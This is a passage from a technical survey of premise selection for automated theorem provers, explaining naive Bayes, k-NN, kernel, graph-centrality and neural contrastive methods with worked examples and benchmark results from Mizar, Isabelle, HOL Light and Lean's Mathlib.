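P(θ | f₁, …, fₙ) / P(¬θ | f₁, …, fₙ) = [P(θ) / P(¬θ)] × [P(f₁, …, fₙ | θ) / P(f₁, …, fₙ | ¬θ)].

The last fraction is impossible to estimate directly, because hardly any two theorems have exactly the same features. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent of each other, both among the theorems whose proofs use p and among the rest. The fraction then splits into one factor for each feature, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

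score(p) = ln [P(θ) / P(¬θ)] + Σ ln [P(fⱼ | θ) / P(fⱼ | ¬θ)].

Take a library of 1,000 theorems in which 20 proofs use p. The feature "prime" occurs in 15 of those 20 theorems and in 50 of the other 980. Before the selector looks at the target, the odds that its proof uses p are 20 to 980, or about 0.020. "Prime" is far more common among the theorems that need p, by a factor of

(15/20) / (50/980) = 14.7.

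For a target with this feature, the odds rise to 14.7 × 20/980 = 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3/1.3, or 23 per cent. A direct count gives the same answer, since the proofs of 15 of the 65 theorems that contain "prime" use p. In logarithms, the score is −3.89 + 2.69 = −1.20.

The independence assumption starts to matter when a second feature is added. Suppose "divides" occurs in 12 of the 20 theorems and in 40 of the other 980. Its factor is also 14.7, so for a target with both features naive Bayes gives odds of 4.41, or 82 per cent. But if every theorem with "divides" also has "prime", then 52 theorems have both features, the proofs of 12 of them use p, and the true proportion is still 23 per cent. Naive Bayes has counted nearly the same evidence twice. This does less harm than the size of the error suggests, because a selector needs only the order of the premises, and many of the scores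 are too high for the same reason.

In its basic form, naive Bayes treats each premise p as a label and learns which features of targets go with that label, without using the statement of p. It can therefore recommend a premise that shares no symbols with the target, if proofs of similar theorems have used it. For the same reason, it has no basis for recommending a premise that no proof has used yet.

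Blanchette and colleagues deal with this second problem in MaSh by giving each premise a set of *extended features*, which contains its own features and those of all the theorems it has helped to prove. MaSh thus combines shared symbols with evidence from proofs. Let t be the number of proofs that use the premise, s(f) the number of those that prove a theorem with feature f, and w(f) the weight of the feature. The score in MaSh is the sum of four terms:

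- 30 ln t, which rewards premises that many proofs use.
- w(f) ln(5 s(f)/t) for each feature f that the target shares with the extended features.
- 0.2 w(f) ln(1 − (s(f) − 1)/t) for each extended feature that the target lacks. This is a small penalty.
- −18 w(f) for each feature of the target that is not among the extended features.

The weight w(f) is the logarithm of the total number of facts divided by the number of facts with feature f. A feature that occurs in every fact has weight 0. In the library of 1,000 theorems, "prime" occurs in 65 and has weight ln(1,000/65) = 2.73. If a target contains "prime" and a premise has never been associated with it, the premise loses 18 × 2.73 = 49 points. A premise used in 200 proofs gets 69 more points from the first term than one used in 20. With these constants, which Blanchette and colleagues chose by experiment, a premise's popularity can outweigh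 a complete mismatch on a fairly rare symbol.

### Copying from similar theorems

The k-nearest-neighbours method, or k-NN, finds the k theorems most similar to the target and recommends the premises used in their proofs. Kaliszyk and Urban, in *Stronger Automation for Flyspeck*, tried it because it is fast and might behave quite differently from naive Bayes, the only method they had used until then.

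In a simple version, the nearness of two theorems is the sum of the weights of the features they share. Each premise in a neighbour's proof gets an equal share of that neighbour's nearness, so a premise counts for less if it is one of many. Suppose the target contains "prime", "divides" and the equals sign. In the library above, "prime" has weight 2.73 and "divides", which occurs in 52 theorems, has weight 2.96. If half the theorems contain the equals sign, its weight is 0.69.

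| Neighbour | Shared features | Nearness | Premises in its proof | Score for each premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem | prime, divides | 5.69 | 2 | 2.84 |
| Second theorem | prime, = | 3.43 | 4 | 0.86 |

A premise that both proofs use scores 3.70. Without weights, the two theorems would be equally near to the target, since each shares two features with it. MaSh increases the difference by raising each weight to the sixth power, so a feature with twice the weight counts 64 times as much. It also recommends the neighbours themselves, because a theorem similar to the target may be useful in proving it. If too few premises have a score above zero, MaSh adds more neighbours.

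On the Flyspeck library, k-NN with features weighted by rarity did 30 per cent better than naive Bayes, which had been the best method fast enough for a library of that size. In their survey, Blanchette and colleagues call this weighting one of the largest improvements in premise selection up to that time, and add that it took only a few lines of code. Naive Bayes needs the weights less, because its formula already compares how often a feature occurs with and without the premise.

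Alama and colleagues used a third method, which also compares the target with earlier theorems but learns how much each comparison should count. They measured similarity with a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)/σ²),

where d(x, y) is the number of features that one theorem has and the other lacks. The similarity is 1 for theorems with identical features and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. The score of premise p for target x is a weighted sum over all earlier theorems x₁, …, xₙ:

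Cₚ(x) = Σ αⱼ,ₚ k(x, xⱼ).

Training fits the weights α to the proof matrix. With Y for that matrix, K for the table of similarities between known theorems, and I for the identity matrix, the best weights for all premises at once are

A = (K + λI)⁻¹ Y,

where λ is a constant that keeps the weights from fitting the known proofs too closely.

This method can learn combinations of features because the Gaussian kernel compares whole sets of features. Naive Bayes adds a fixed amount for each feature, so it cannot learn, for example, that a premise helps when exactly one of two features is present. But K has an entry for every pair of theorems. It has 4.3 million entries for the 2,078 Mizar theorems that Alama and colleagues used, and would have 40 billion for a library of 200,000 theorems. According to the survey, kernel methods did well on small benchmarks, but researchers had not scaled them up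 to the libraries hammers work with.

### How the methods compare

The published comparisons of these methods date from 2011 to 2023. They rank them against one another but do not show how the methods would perform against the selectors of 2026.

Alama and colleagues gave the prover Vampire ten seconds for each of the 2,078 theorems and varied only how it got its premises. For the two learned selectors, the table shows the result with the list length that worked best.

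| Source of premises | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| SInE, with Vampire's standard settings | 548 |
| Naive Bayes, first 70 suggestions | 722 |
| Gaussian kernel, first 60 suggestions | 795 |
| Minimised dependencies of the stored proof | 1,105 |

Both learned selectors clearly beat SInE, which uses no proofs. The kernel's lead over naive Bayes shrinks if Vampire divides the ten seconds between a short list of premises and a longer one. Vampire then proves 824 theorems with the kernel and 788 with naive Bayes. For about the first 800 theorems in library order, when there were few premises to choose from, Vampire did about as well with the kernel's suggestions as with the stored dependencies. After that, its results with the kernel fell further and further behind.

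In Isabelle, Blanchette and colleagues compared MePo and MaSh on 4,896 lemmas from six collections of proofs, on subjects from probability theory to a Java-like programming language. For each collection, they averaged the ranks that each selector gave to the premises used in the stored proofs. The averages ranged from 267 to 735 for MePo, and from 41 to 132 for MaSh with naive Bayes. They warn that this test favours MaSh, which had learned from proofs of the same kind, so they also ran four provers for ten seconds each. With the best list length for each selector, 181 premises for MaSh and 724 for MePo, the provers proved 48.2 per cent of the lemmas from MaSh's suggestions and 38.9 per cent from MePo's. MeSh, which combines the two selectors, did slightly better than MaSh alone, so shared symbols still helped beyond what MaSh had learned from proofs.

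Geesing ported these selectors to Lean and tested them on 8,996 theorems from Mathlib. The average rank of a recorded dependency was 132 with naive Bayes and 126 with k-NN, within or close to the range of the Isabelle results, but 1,703 with MePo. Geesing attributes MePo's poor result mainly to the number of dependencies, 29.3 per theorem in Mathlib against about six in the Isabelle collections, and adds that the Lean version of MePo may lack some of the refinements in Isabelle's. Many of the extra dependencies are probably routine references that Lean inserts into proofs. A learned selector can pick these up from earlier proofs because they recur there, but they often have little to do with the symbols a person would notice in the target. MePo's result in Lean is therefore weak evidence about how well it finds the premises that matter. Running a prover would have been a fairer test, but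 Geesing did not do this.

Richer features have brought smaller gains than learning from proofs. Jakubův and colleagues tested naive Bayes and k-NN with four sets of features on 2,896 Mizar theorems held out from training. They measured what fraction of a known proof's premises appeared among the first 100 suggestions.

| Features | k-NN | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols and paths through the formula tree | 82.3% | 87.0% |
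| Anti-unification patterns | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| Range over all four sets | 81.8–82.9% | 83.5–87.5% |

Replacing k-NN with naive Bayes gains almost five percentage points, compared with about half a point for replacing paths with anti-unification patterns. Features matter to some extent, since naive Bayes does four points worse with the worst of the four sets. These selectors could also learn from proofs that come later in the library. When Jakubův and colleagues stopped naive Bayes learning from proofs that use later results, its share fell from 83.5 to 82.7 per cent with the same features.

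Whether k-NN or naive Bayes does better depends on the library. Naive Bayes was ahead on Mizar in 2023 and in most of the Isabelle collections, but k-NN did better on Flyspeck once it had rarity weights, and it was slightly ahead in Lean. The two methods also make different mistakes, so combining them helps. Jakubův and colleagues did this with the harmonic mean of the two ranks, which strongly favours a premise that either method ranks near the top. A premise at rank 1 in one list and rank 100 in the other gets a combined rank of about 2, compared with an ordinary average of 50.5. With this rule the share rose to 88.9 per cent.

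By then, researchers were also using simple methods to narrow the choices for slower ones. Jakubův and colleagues used k-NN to reduce the library to 512 candidates for each target, which a neural network then reranked. Their prover solved 1,089 problems with the network's selection, compared with 870 with k-NN alone. The best list of suggestions by the measure in the table came from combining four methods, including this network and naive Bayes, which had half of the total weight. The first 100 places in that list contained 91.5 per cent of the premises.

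## How often a result is used and where it stands in the library

A naive Bayes selector sets a premise's initial odds from the number of proofs that use it, before taking the target into account. This number roughly measures general usefulness, meaning how much a premise helps on average over many targets. General usefulness can differ greatly from usefulness for one target. Suppose one lemma raises a prover's chance of success by 0.9 for 10 targets in 1,000 and does nothing for the rest, while another raises it by 0.01 for 900 of the 1,000. Both raise it by 0.009 on average, but for any of those 10 targets the first lemma helps at least ninety times as much.

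### Popularity and nearness

In the library of 1,000 theorems from the previous section, naive Bayes starts a premise used in 200 proofs at odds of 200 to 800, and one used in 20 proofs at odds of 20 to 980. The target's features must favour the rarer premise by a factor of more than 12 for it to rank higher. The feature "prime" alone could do this, since its factor was 14.7.

The k-nearest-neighbours method also measures popularity, but only among theorems that resemble the target. In the version in *Premise Selection and External Provers for HOL4* (2015), each neighbour counts as a use of itself, so if every theorem in the library were a neighbour with weight 1, a premise's score would be its number of uses plus one.

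A selector that used popularity alone would give every target the same list. By Li and colleagues' counts for Mathlib, the ten most cited declarations receive 7.4 per cent of all the arrows in the dependency graph. The average declaration has 27 dependencies, so a list of these ten would contain about two of them, a precision of 20 per cent. A prover would still gain almost nothing from the list, because most of the ten concern notation, conversions between types, or equality, and Lean usually inserts references to them automatically.

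Even popular lemmas with mathematical content can be poor suggestions. *DAPS* argues that language models have already memorised the popular lemmas, and that these push rare or recently added ones out of the list of suggestions. Suggesting a premise does not raise the chance of a proof if the prover in effect already has it. This objection doesn't apply to classical provers such as E, which can use only the premises they are given.

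Nearness in the library is another possible clue, because authors tend to put related results in the same file. In Mathlib, at least 9.6 per cent of arrows stay within one file. The share is a minimum because Li and colleagues lack file data for 29.9 per cent of arrows. If Mathlib's 7,563 files were equally large and dependencies fell on them at random, only about one arrow in 7,563 would stay within its file. The actual share is more than 700 times that. A candidate from the target's own file is thus far more likely to be a dependency than one from elsewhere, but a selector restricted to that file would miss most dependencies.

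Imports narrow the search for premises less than one might expect. When one Mathlib file imports another, it uses a median of 1.6 per cent of the declarations there, and 92.2 per cent of the dependencies between files are on files imported only indirectly, through other files. Li and colleagues did not test whether a selector ranks premises better when given their locations in the library, so these figures do not measure a gain in recall.

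### Three measures of centrality

Counting uses ignores whether the results that use a premise are themselves important. Network researchers have other measures of a node's *centrality*, or importance in a network, and a small example shows how they differ. Bauer, Petković and Todorovski (2023), in *MLFMF*, describe a library of five entries that leads up to the commutativity of addition:

- N defines the natural numbers, starting from 0 and adding 1 repeatedly.
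- "+" defines addition on N.
- L1 is the lemma that m + 0 = m.
- L2 is the lemma that m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1.
- T is the theorem that m + n = n + m. Its proof uses both lemmas.

The original graph has an arrow for every reference. The version here omits any arrow that a longer path already implies, which leaves T → L1, T → L2, L1 → +, L2 → + and + → N.

The *in-degree* of an entry is the number of arrows that point to it. *PageRank*, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, gives more weight to arrows from important entries. Imagine a walk that follows a random outgoing arrow with probability α at each step and otherwise jumps to a random entry. The PageRank of an entry is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run:

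PR(v) = (1 − α)/n + α Σ PR(u)/out(u).

The sum runs over all entries u with an arrow to v, out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, n is the number of entries, and α is usually 0.85. When the walk reaches an entry with no outgoing arrows, such as N, it jumps to a random entry.

*Betweenness* measures how often an entry lies on the shortest paths between others. The betweenness of an entry v is the share of shortest paths from s to t that pass through v, summed over all pairs of other entries s and t.

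| Entry | In-degree | PageRank | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| + | 2 | 0.31 | 3 |
| L1 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Addition has the highest in-degree, but N has the highest PageRank because its only incoming arrow comes from addition, which passes all its weight to N. Addition also has the highest betweenness, since every path from T, L1 or L2 to N goes through it. The paths from T are split equally between the two lemmas. T ranks last or joint last on every measure, although the other four entries were there to prove it.

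### What centrality finds in Mathlib

Across all of Mathlib, very different declarations rank highest on the three measures. Li and colleagues found none in the top ten on all three.

| Measure | Near the top | What these declarations do |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree | OfNat.ofNat, Eq.refl, DFunLike.coe | interpret numerals, state that x = x, treat objects as functions |
| PageRank | CategoryTheory.Category.mk, OfNat.mk | build categories and numerals |
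| Betweenness | Real, Real.ofCauchy, Real.pi | define the real numbers and π |

Category.mk ranks first by PageRank but is not among the top twenty by in-degree. It ranks first because about 60,000 declarations in category theory depend on it. The declarations with high betweenness connect algebra with analysis, because many paths between the two pass through the construction of the real numbers from the rationals. Li and colleagues estimated betweenness from a sample of 500 declarations, so only the top of that ranking is reliable.

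Eq.refl, the fact that everything equals itself, ranks second in Mathlib by number of citations, with 69,580. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a basic result of number theory about solving several divisibility conditions at once, is not in the top 100. Li and colleagues conclude that centrality measures such as citation count reflect technical utility rather than mathematical depth. The stronger evidence for this is that nearly all of the few theorems with very high citation counts are rules for reasoning about equality. The absence of one famous theorem is weaker evidence, since a library may state it in several versions and so divide its citations. Half of all theorems in Mathlib have at most one citation.

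In Mathlib, 44.8 per cent of theorems have no citations within the library. Some are there mainly for completeness. A program in Mathlib copies theorems about multiplication into versions about addition, and 92.2 per cent of the theorems in one group with many such copies have no citations. Other uncited theorems are the results that people built the rest of the theory to reach. Mathlib's longest chain of imports, with 153 steps, ends in a file about prime numbers in arithmetic progressions, and no other Mathlib file imports it. A low count is a reason for a selector to rank a premise low, but it is a poor measure of a theorem's importance to mathematicians.

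### Finding lemmas worth naming

The premises in a library are the results that someone chose to name. Every step in a formal proof also establishes a statement, and a few of these statements might be good premises for other proofs. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) searched for such statements in HOL Light and Flyspeck. Flyspeck had 23,323 named theorems but about 1.7 billion inference steps, so the search needed a measure of general usefulness that a program could compute quickly.

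Their main formulas combine three quantities for each statement i:

- D(i) measures how much work it takes to derive i. It is 1 if i is an axiom or already has a name, and otherwise the sum of D(j) over the statements j from which i follows directly.
- U(i) measures how much depends on i. It is 1 if i already has a name, and otherwise the sum of U(j) over the statements j that use i directly.
- S(i) is the number of symbols in i.

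The basic score is

Q₁(i) = U(i) · D(i) / S(i).

A high D means a prover would have trouble deriving the lemma again, and a high U means many proofs could use it. Dividing by size matters because a long statement in HOL Light is often two lemmas joined by "and". The variants Q₂ and Q₃ divide by S(i)² and 1.1^S(i) instead.

Suppose an unnamed lemma x follows from four named theorems through some intermediate steps, so D(x) = 4. One named theorem uses x directly. A second unnamed lemma, y, follows from x and one more named theorem, and two further named theorems use y. Then U(y) = 2, D(y) = 4 + 1 = 5 and U(x) = 1 + 2 = 3. If both lemmas have six symbols, Q₁ is 3 · 4/6 = 2 for x and 2 · 5/6 = 1.67 for y. The program therefore names x first and recalculates. Because x now counts as a single dependency, D(y) falls to 2 and the score of y falls to 0.67. Recalculating makes the program less likely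 to fill the library with lemmas that are small steps apart.

Kaliszyk and Urban also tried PageRank, which ranks a lemma highly if important lemmas use it, and reverse PageRank, which ranks a lemma highly if it depends on important ones. Another method selected the lemmas that would simplify the dependency graph most. If a lemma depends on d named results and u named results depend on it, naming the lemma replaces d · u arrows with d + u. Naming x would replace twelve arrows with seven.

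The table shows, for each criterion, how many of 1,954 core HOL Light theorems the provers could prove once the library included the best lemmas by that criterion. Each figure combines several runs, and the number of runs may vary between rows, so small differences mean little.

| Criterion for adding lemmas | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| U · D / S | 1,148 |
| U · D / S² | 1,132 |
| No lemmas added | 1,064 |
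| PageRank plus reverse PageRank, divided by S | 1,039 |
| U / S | 1,025 |
| Simplest dependency graph | 924 |
| D / S | 877 |
| PageRank | 826 |

Uses and dependencies work better together than either does alone. PageRank by itself does worst, probably in part because it doesn't account for size and so ranks long conjunctions highly.

These runs gave the selection an advantage, because the program scored the lemmas using the whole library, including proofs that come after the target. In the strictest test, Kaliszyk and Urban scored lemmas for each target using only earlier proofs, which they could do for only every tenth theorem. The share of theorems proved rose from 61.7 to 64.8 per cent, a difference of about six theorems. When they allowed lemmas from the target's own proof, the share proved in the full set reached 76.5 per cent, but a lemma one step before the target may be as hard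 to prove as the target.

The share of 1,796 Flyspeck theorems proved automatically rose from 36.4 to 44.2 per cent. Only part of this gain came from the new lemmas, since the new system also had better learning methods and prover settings. Kaliszyk and Urban estimate that these improvements alone would have raised the share to about 42 per cent, which leaves a relative gain of about 5 per cent from the lemmas. They think 10 per cent is more realistic, because they had not yet trained the lemma methods on proofs found by automated provers.

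The number of added lemmas also mattered. The provers proved 517 of the Flyspeck theorems with no added lemmas, 661 with 60,000, and only 378 with all of the more than one million candidates. Estimating a lemma's general usefulness is therefore worthwhile even when a selector will later choose premises for each theorem, because too many poor candidates make that choice harder.

Some of the lemmas that helped were trivial. One proof used the facts that (−1) · (−1) = 1 and that m + (−m) = 0, both of which follow easily from more general theorems in the library. Another added lemma helped prove that −f is measurable if f is, even though it was almost identical to the library's theorem that c · f is measurable for any constant c. Kaliszyk and Urban think it helped because translation into the prover's language preserved its form better.

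### Following the graph from the target

Lemma mining also illustrates the objection that popularity is a poor measure of usefulness because it depends on how people organise the library. A fact needed in 100 proofs has 100 uses if the library states it as a lemma, but if each author derives it within their own proof, there is no lemma to count. If the library contains duplicates of a lemma, its uses are split among them. A change in how Lean treats notation can also alter thousands of arrows in the dependency graph without changing the mathematics. A result's location in the library depends on people's choices too. Li and colleagues compared Mathlib's files, its naming scheme and the clusters in its dependency graph, using a measure that is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. Files and names scored 0.71, while names and dependency clusters scored only 0.34.

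One reply is that a selector need not use the same centrality for every target. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, use *personalised PageRank*, in which the walk keeps returning to results that resemble the target instead of jumping anywhere in the library. Their system, LeanGraphSearch, first uses neural networks to compare the query with the text of Mathlib's declarations. The 50 best matches become the *seeds*, each with a share of the total weight in proportion to its relevance score. The system then repeats the update

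p⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = r v + (1 − r) p⁽ᵏ⁾P + (1 − r) d⁽ᵏ⁾ v.

Here p⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the probability of being at each declaration after k steps, v lists the weights of the seeds, and P contains the probabilities of moving along each arrow. The number d⁽ᵏ⁾ is the total probability at declarations with no outgoing arrows, which the last term sends back to the seeds. The restart probability r is 0.15.

On the five-entry library, the result depends heavily on the seed.

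| Entry | Ordinary PageRank | Only seed is T | Only seed is L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| + | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| L1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| L2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| T | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0 |

Suppose someone wants to prove a new theorem similar to T. If the text search finds T, the walk reaches both lemmas used in T's proof, even if their wording is nothing like the query. If the search finds only L1, the walk never reaches L2, because arrows lead from a result to what it uses, not to other results used in the same proofs. Personalisation excludes everything the seeds don't depend on, but it still favours foundations among what remains. With T as the seed, for example, the definitions of addition and the natural numbers score higher than the lemmas.

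Xu and colleagues correct for this with a separate penalty. They combine the seeds with the 200 declarations that score highest on personalised PageRank, then keep at most 100 of them by the formula

h = q + p − 0.05 ln(1 + number of incoming and outgoing arrows),

where q is the relevance score from the text and p the score from the walk, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A declaration with 90,000 arrows loses 0.57, and one with 20 arrows loses 0.15. A neural network then compares the survivors with the query again. In the final ranking, a declaration whose graph score is two standard deviations above the average gains only 0.01, on top of a text score between 0 and 1. So the graph mainly supplies candidates, and the text decides their order.

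Xu and colleagues tested the method on 810 descriptions of Mathlib declarations in ordinary language, each with one correct answer. Its recall@100 was 94.7 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for LeanSearch v2, which uses the same kind of text search without the graph. The best earlier result was LeanFinder's 87.5 per cent, 7.2 points below the new method. Ranking near the top of the list improved only slightly, with nDCG@10 rising from 0.616 to 0.629. LeanSearch v2 had gained only 0.6 points of recall between its 50th and 100th suggestions, which suggests that most of the answers it missed were far down its list.

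One query described a natural transformation, a notion from category theory, as a family of maps between two functors. The text search found NatTrans.mk, the function that builds natural transformations, but the definition, NatTrans, was not in its first 100 results. The walk found the definition because NatTrans.mk refers to it, and LeanGraphSearch ranked it third. In two similar queries, the walk also went from the function that builds an object to the object's definition.

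These examples weaken the reply to the objection about organisation. The graph helped because Lean stores a definition and the function that builds its instances as separate declarations with an arrow between them, which is a feature of how the library is organised. The test also measured how well the system finds a declaration that someone has described, which is easier than finding a premise for an unknown proof. Xu and colleagues do report gains in the share of a whole proof's premises found and in the number of theorems proved, but these gains are smaller.

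### Learning from the graph

In personalised PageRank, the researchers decide how relevance spreads along the arrows. Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025), in *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, trained a graph neural network to learn this from proofs. They started with ReProver's *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text of each premise and of each *proof state*, meaning what remains to be proved at some point in a proof. The network updates the embedding h of each premise p by the rule

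new h(p) = σ(W₀ h(p) + Σᵣ Wᵣ · average of h(u)).

The average is over all results u that p refers to in a particular way r, for example in a hypothesis or in the conclusion. The network learns a separate table of weights Wᵣ for each kind of reference. W₀ is the table for the premise's own embedding, and σ is a fixed function that lets the network learn more than weighted sums. If a theorem mentions prime numbers, the first update adds information about the definition of a prime to the theorem's embedding. The second and final update adds information about whatever that definition mentions. The network updates the embeddings of proof states in a similar way, then gives a high relevance score to premises whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the proof state's.

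Petrovčič and colleagues left out references from inside proofs so that the network could not memorise which premises a proof uses. They compared the network with ReProver, which uses text alone, on a standard Lean benchmark for finding the premises needed in the next proof step. The network raised Recall@1 from 13.4 to 18.0 per cent and Recall@10 from 39.6 to 50.0 per cent. They then removed parts of the graph to see how much each contributed.

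| Version | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| ReProver, text only | 39.6% |
| Average of six graph networks | 50.0% |
| One graph network | 48.5% |
| One network, without arrows between premises | 49.3% |
| One network, without arrows between proof states and premises | 50.0% |

Removing either set of arrows slightly improved the result. Petrovčič and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the gain over ReProver may come from how they trained the network rather than from the graph. For example, their training compared each correct premise with all the other premises in the library, whereas ReProver's used only a sample. They did not report a run with both sets of arrows removed, so each set may make up for the loss of the other.

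DAPS outperforms the selector in the hammer by Zhu and colleagues. It adds information about each premise's neighbours in the graph, up to two arrows away. It counts incoming and outgoing arrows as separate features, because theorems usually have few incoming and many outgoing arrows, while basic definitions have the reverse. But DAPS also trains on whole groups of premises at once and on data from 53 other Lean projects, so again the lead does not measure the effect of the graph alone.

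## Neural networks that match theorems with premises

Naive Bayes and k-NN compare statements by features that researchers chose, such as symbols and subterms. A neural network can instead learn to turn the text of a statement into a vector, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network until a target theorem's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embeddings of the premises its proof uses.

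### Scoring by the angle between two vectors

In the usual design, one network (the *encoder*) turns the target into a vector u, and a second turns each premise into a vector v. The two encoders may share some or all of their parameters. The relevance score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

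The target is again RELAT_1:8, R ∩ (dom R × rng R) = R. Suppose an encoder gives it the vector (1, 0). Real vectors are much longer, and the numbers here are invented.

| Premise | In the stored proof? | Vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOOLE_1:28: if X ⊆ Y, then X ∩ Y = X | yes | (4, 3) | 0.8 |
| For every relation R, dom(R⁻¹) = rng R | no | (3, 4) | 0.6 |
| n + 0 = n | no | (0, 5) | 0 |

The first cosine is (1 · 4 + 0 · 3)/(1 · 5) = 0.8.

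This design is fast because a premise's vector doesn't depend on the target, so the selector can compute all the premise vectors in advance. For a new target, it runs the encoder only once and compares the result with the stored vectors. Zhu and colleagues report that their selector, LeanPremise, usually takes about a second in Mathlib without a graphics processor. Unlike basic naive Bayes, an encoder can also score a premise that no proof has used yet.

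### The contrastive loss

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is, and training changes the network to reduce it. Most recent selectors use a *contrastive* loss, which compares a used premise with unused ones. Let s⁺ be the cosine of the target with a used premise and s₁, …, sₙ its cosines with n unused premises. Then

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ].

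The constant τ is the *temperature*. The fraction in brackets is the used premise's share of the total, and the loss falls to 0 as this share approaches 1. With τ = 0.1, the three premises in the table contribute exp(8) = 2,981, exp(6) = 403 and exp(0) = 1. The used premise's share is 2,981/3,385 = 0.88, so the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. If the first two cosines were swapped, the share would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13.

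The temperature is necessary because cosines range only from −1 to 1. With τ = 1, even a perfect result (a cosine of 1 for the used premise and −1 for the other two) would give the used premise a share of only 0.79. LeanPremise uses a temperature of 0.05.

The network learns most from the unused premises with the largest shares, because a slight rise in an unused premise's cosine raises the loss in proportion to that premise's share. The result about R⁻¹ has a share of 0.12 and n + 0 = n has a share of 0.0003, so training pushes the first away about 400 times as strongly as the second. A network trained only on unused premises like n + 0 = n would soon learn little more.

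Researchers therefore choose these *negative examples* with care. The ones that require the least computation are the premises of other targets in the same *batch*, the group the network processes together, because their vectors are already available. But a popular premise may belong to several proofs in the batch, and using it as a negative example would teach the network to separate it from a target that does use it. LeanPremise leaves such pairs out of the loss. Many library results occur in no proof, so batches built from proofs never include them, and researchers also add randomly chosen premises.

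*Hard negatives* are unused premises that are hard for the network to distinguish from used ones. One way to find them is to run the partly trained network and take the unused premises it ranks highly. Choosing negatives this way worsens the false-negative problem described in the second section, because a highly ranked unused premise is more likely than a random one to belong to another proof of the target.

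### Reading the target and premise together

The encoder processes a premise before the target is known, so the vector has to summarise anything that might be relevant to a future target. A *reranker* avoids this by processing the target and one premise together as a single text. It can relate each word of the premise to each word of the target, so in principle it could check whether the target satisfies the premise's assumptions. However, the network has to run once for every pair, which is too slow for a whole library.

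Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Magnushammer*, combined the two designs for Isabelle, where a typical proof has 30,000 to 50,000 available premises. The first stage selects the 1,024 premises with the highest cosine similarity to the target. The second stage takes each of these together with the target as input and estimates the probability that the premise is relevant. To train the second stage, they matched every used premise with 15 hard negatives from the first stage's top 1,024.

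Reranking raised the share of test problems proved from 54.2 to 56.3 per cent, a small gain that required about a thousand extra runs per target. Zhu and colleagues found no gain in early experiments with Lean and left the reranker out. They argue that reranking helps little once a hammer takes at least 16 premises, because including a premise matters more than its rank in the list.

### From DeepMath to LeanPremise

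The first neural selectors were classifiers that assigned a probability to each pair of target and premise. *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) embedded the target and premise separately and passed both vectors to a further network. Using the best of the resulting rankings, the prover E proved 67.9 per cent of 2,742 Mizar theorems, compared with 65.1 per cent using k-NN. Training with hard negatives had doubled the number of theorems E could prove from the first 16 suggestions. *HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) provided a large set of proof steps from higher-order logic for training networks to distinguish steps that a final proof uses from those it doesn't. FormulaNet, from *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding* (2017), turned each formula into a graph of its symbols and repeatedly updated each symbol's vector from those of its neighbours.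 It classified 90.3 per cent of the HolStep steps correctly, up from 83.0 per cent for the best network in the original HolStep tests. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a later move from graph networks to pre-trained language models, which had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text or code.

Three later selectors use such language models as encoders, but they differ in their training data and losses.

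| | Magnushammer | ReProver | LeanPremise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Isabelle and its Archive | Mathlib | Mathlib |
| Premises that count as used | those in the next proof step | those named in the next proof step | those in the whole proof |
| Loss | contrastive, plus a reranker | squared error | contrastive, without mislabelled pairs |
| Negative examples | same batch, random, hard ones for the reranker | same batch, same file, random | same batch, random |

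Mikuła and colleagues trained Magnushammer on 4.4 million pairs of proof state and premise. Of these, 1.1 million came from human proofs and the rest from proofs that Sledgehammer found. The Sledgehammer proofs often used different premises, which makes false negatives less likely. In a test using a smaller network, the extra pairs raised the share of problems proved from 54.0 to 56.3 per cent.

Magnushammer was evaluated by how many problems its suggestions helped prove, rather than by recall. Isabelle's own tactics tried to prove each of 1,000 problems from the Archive of Formal Proofs using the first suggestion, the first two, the first four and so on up to 1,024. They proved 59.5 per cent of the problems with Magnushammer's suggestions. With the same procedure, they proved 30.6 per cent using suggestions from BM25, a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words and favours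 rare ones. Sledgehammer proved 38.3 per cent, but it sends premises to outside provers, so its result does not depend on premise selection alone.

**ReProver.** Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023), in *LeanDojo*, trained their selector to make the cosine 1 for used premises and 0 for unused ones, by minimising the squared differences. In the example above, the loss would be (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0)² = 0.40. This loss can favour a worse ranking. Cosines of 1, 0.9 and 0 rank the used premise first but give a loss of 0.81, whereas cosines of 0.5, 0.55 and 0 rank an unused premise first and give only 0.55. The contrastive loss is lower for the correct ranking, at 0.31 compared with 0.98.

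Yang and colleagues' main innovation was how they chose candidates. Their first version often retrieved the wrong premise from the right file, so they took some negative examples from the same file as the premise the proof used. They also restricted the search to accessible premises, which reduced the average number of candidates from about 130,000 to 33,000. The table shows recall for the premises in the next proof step.

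| Version | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 13.5% | 38.4% |
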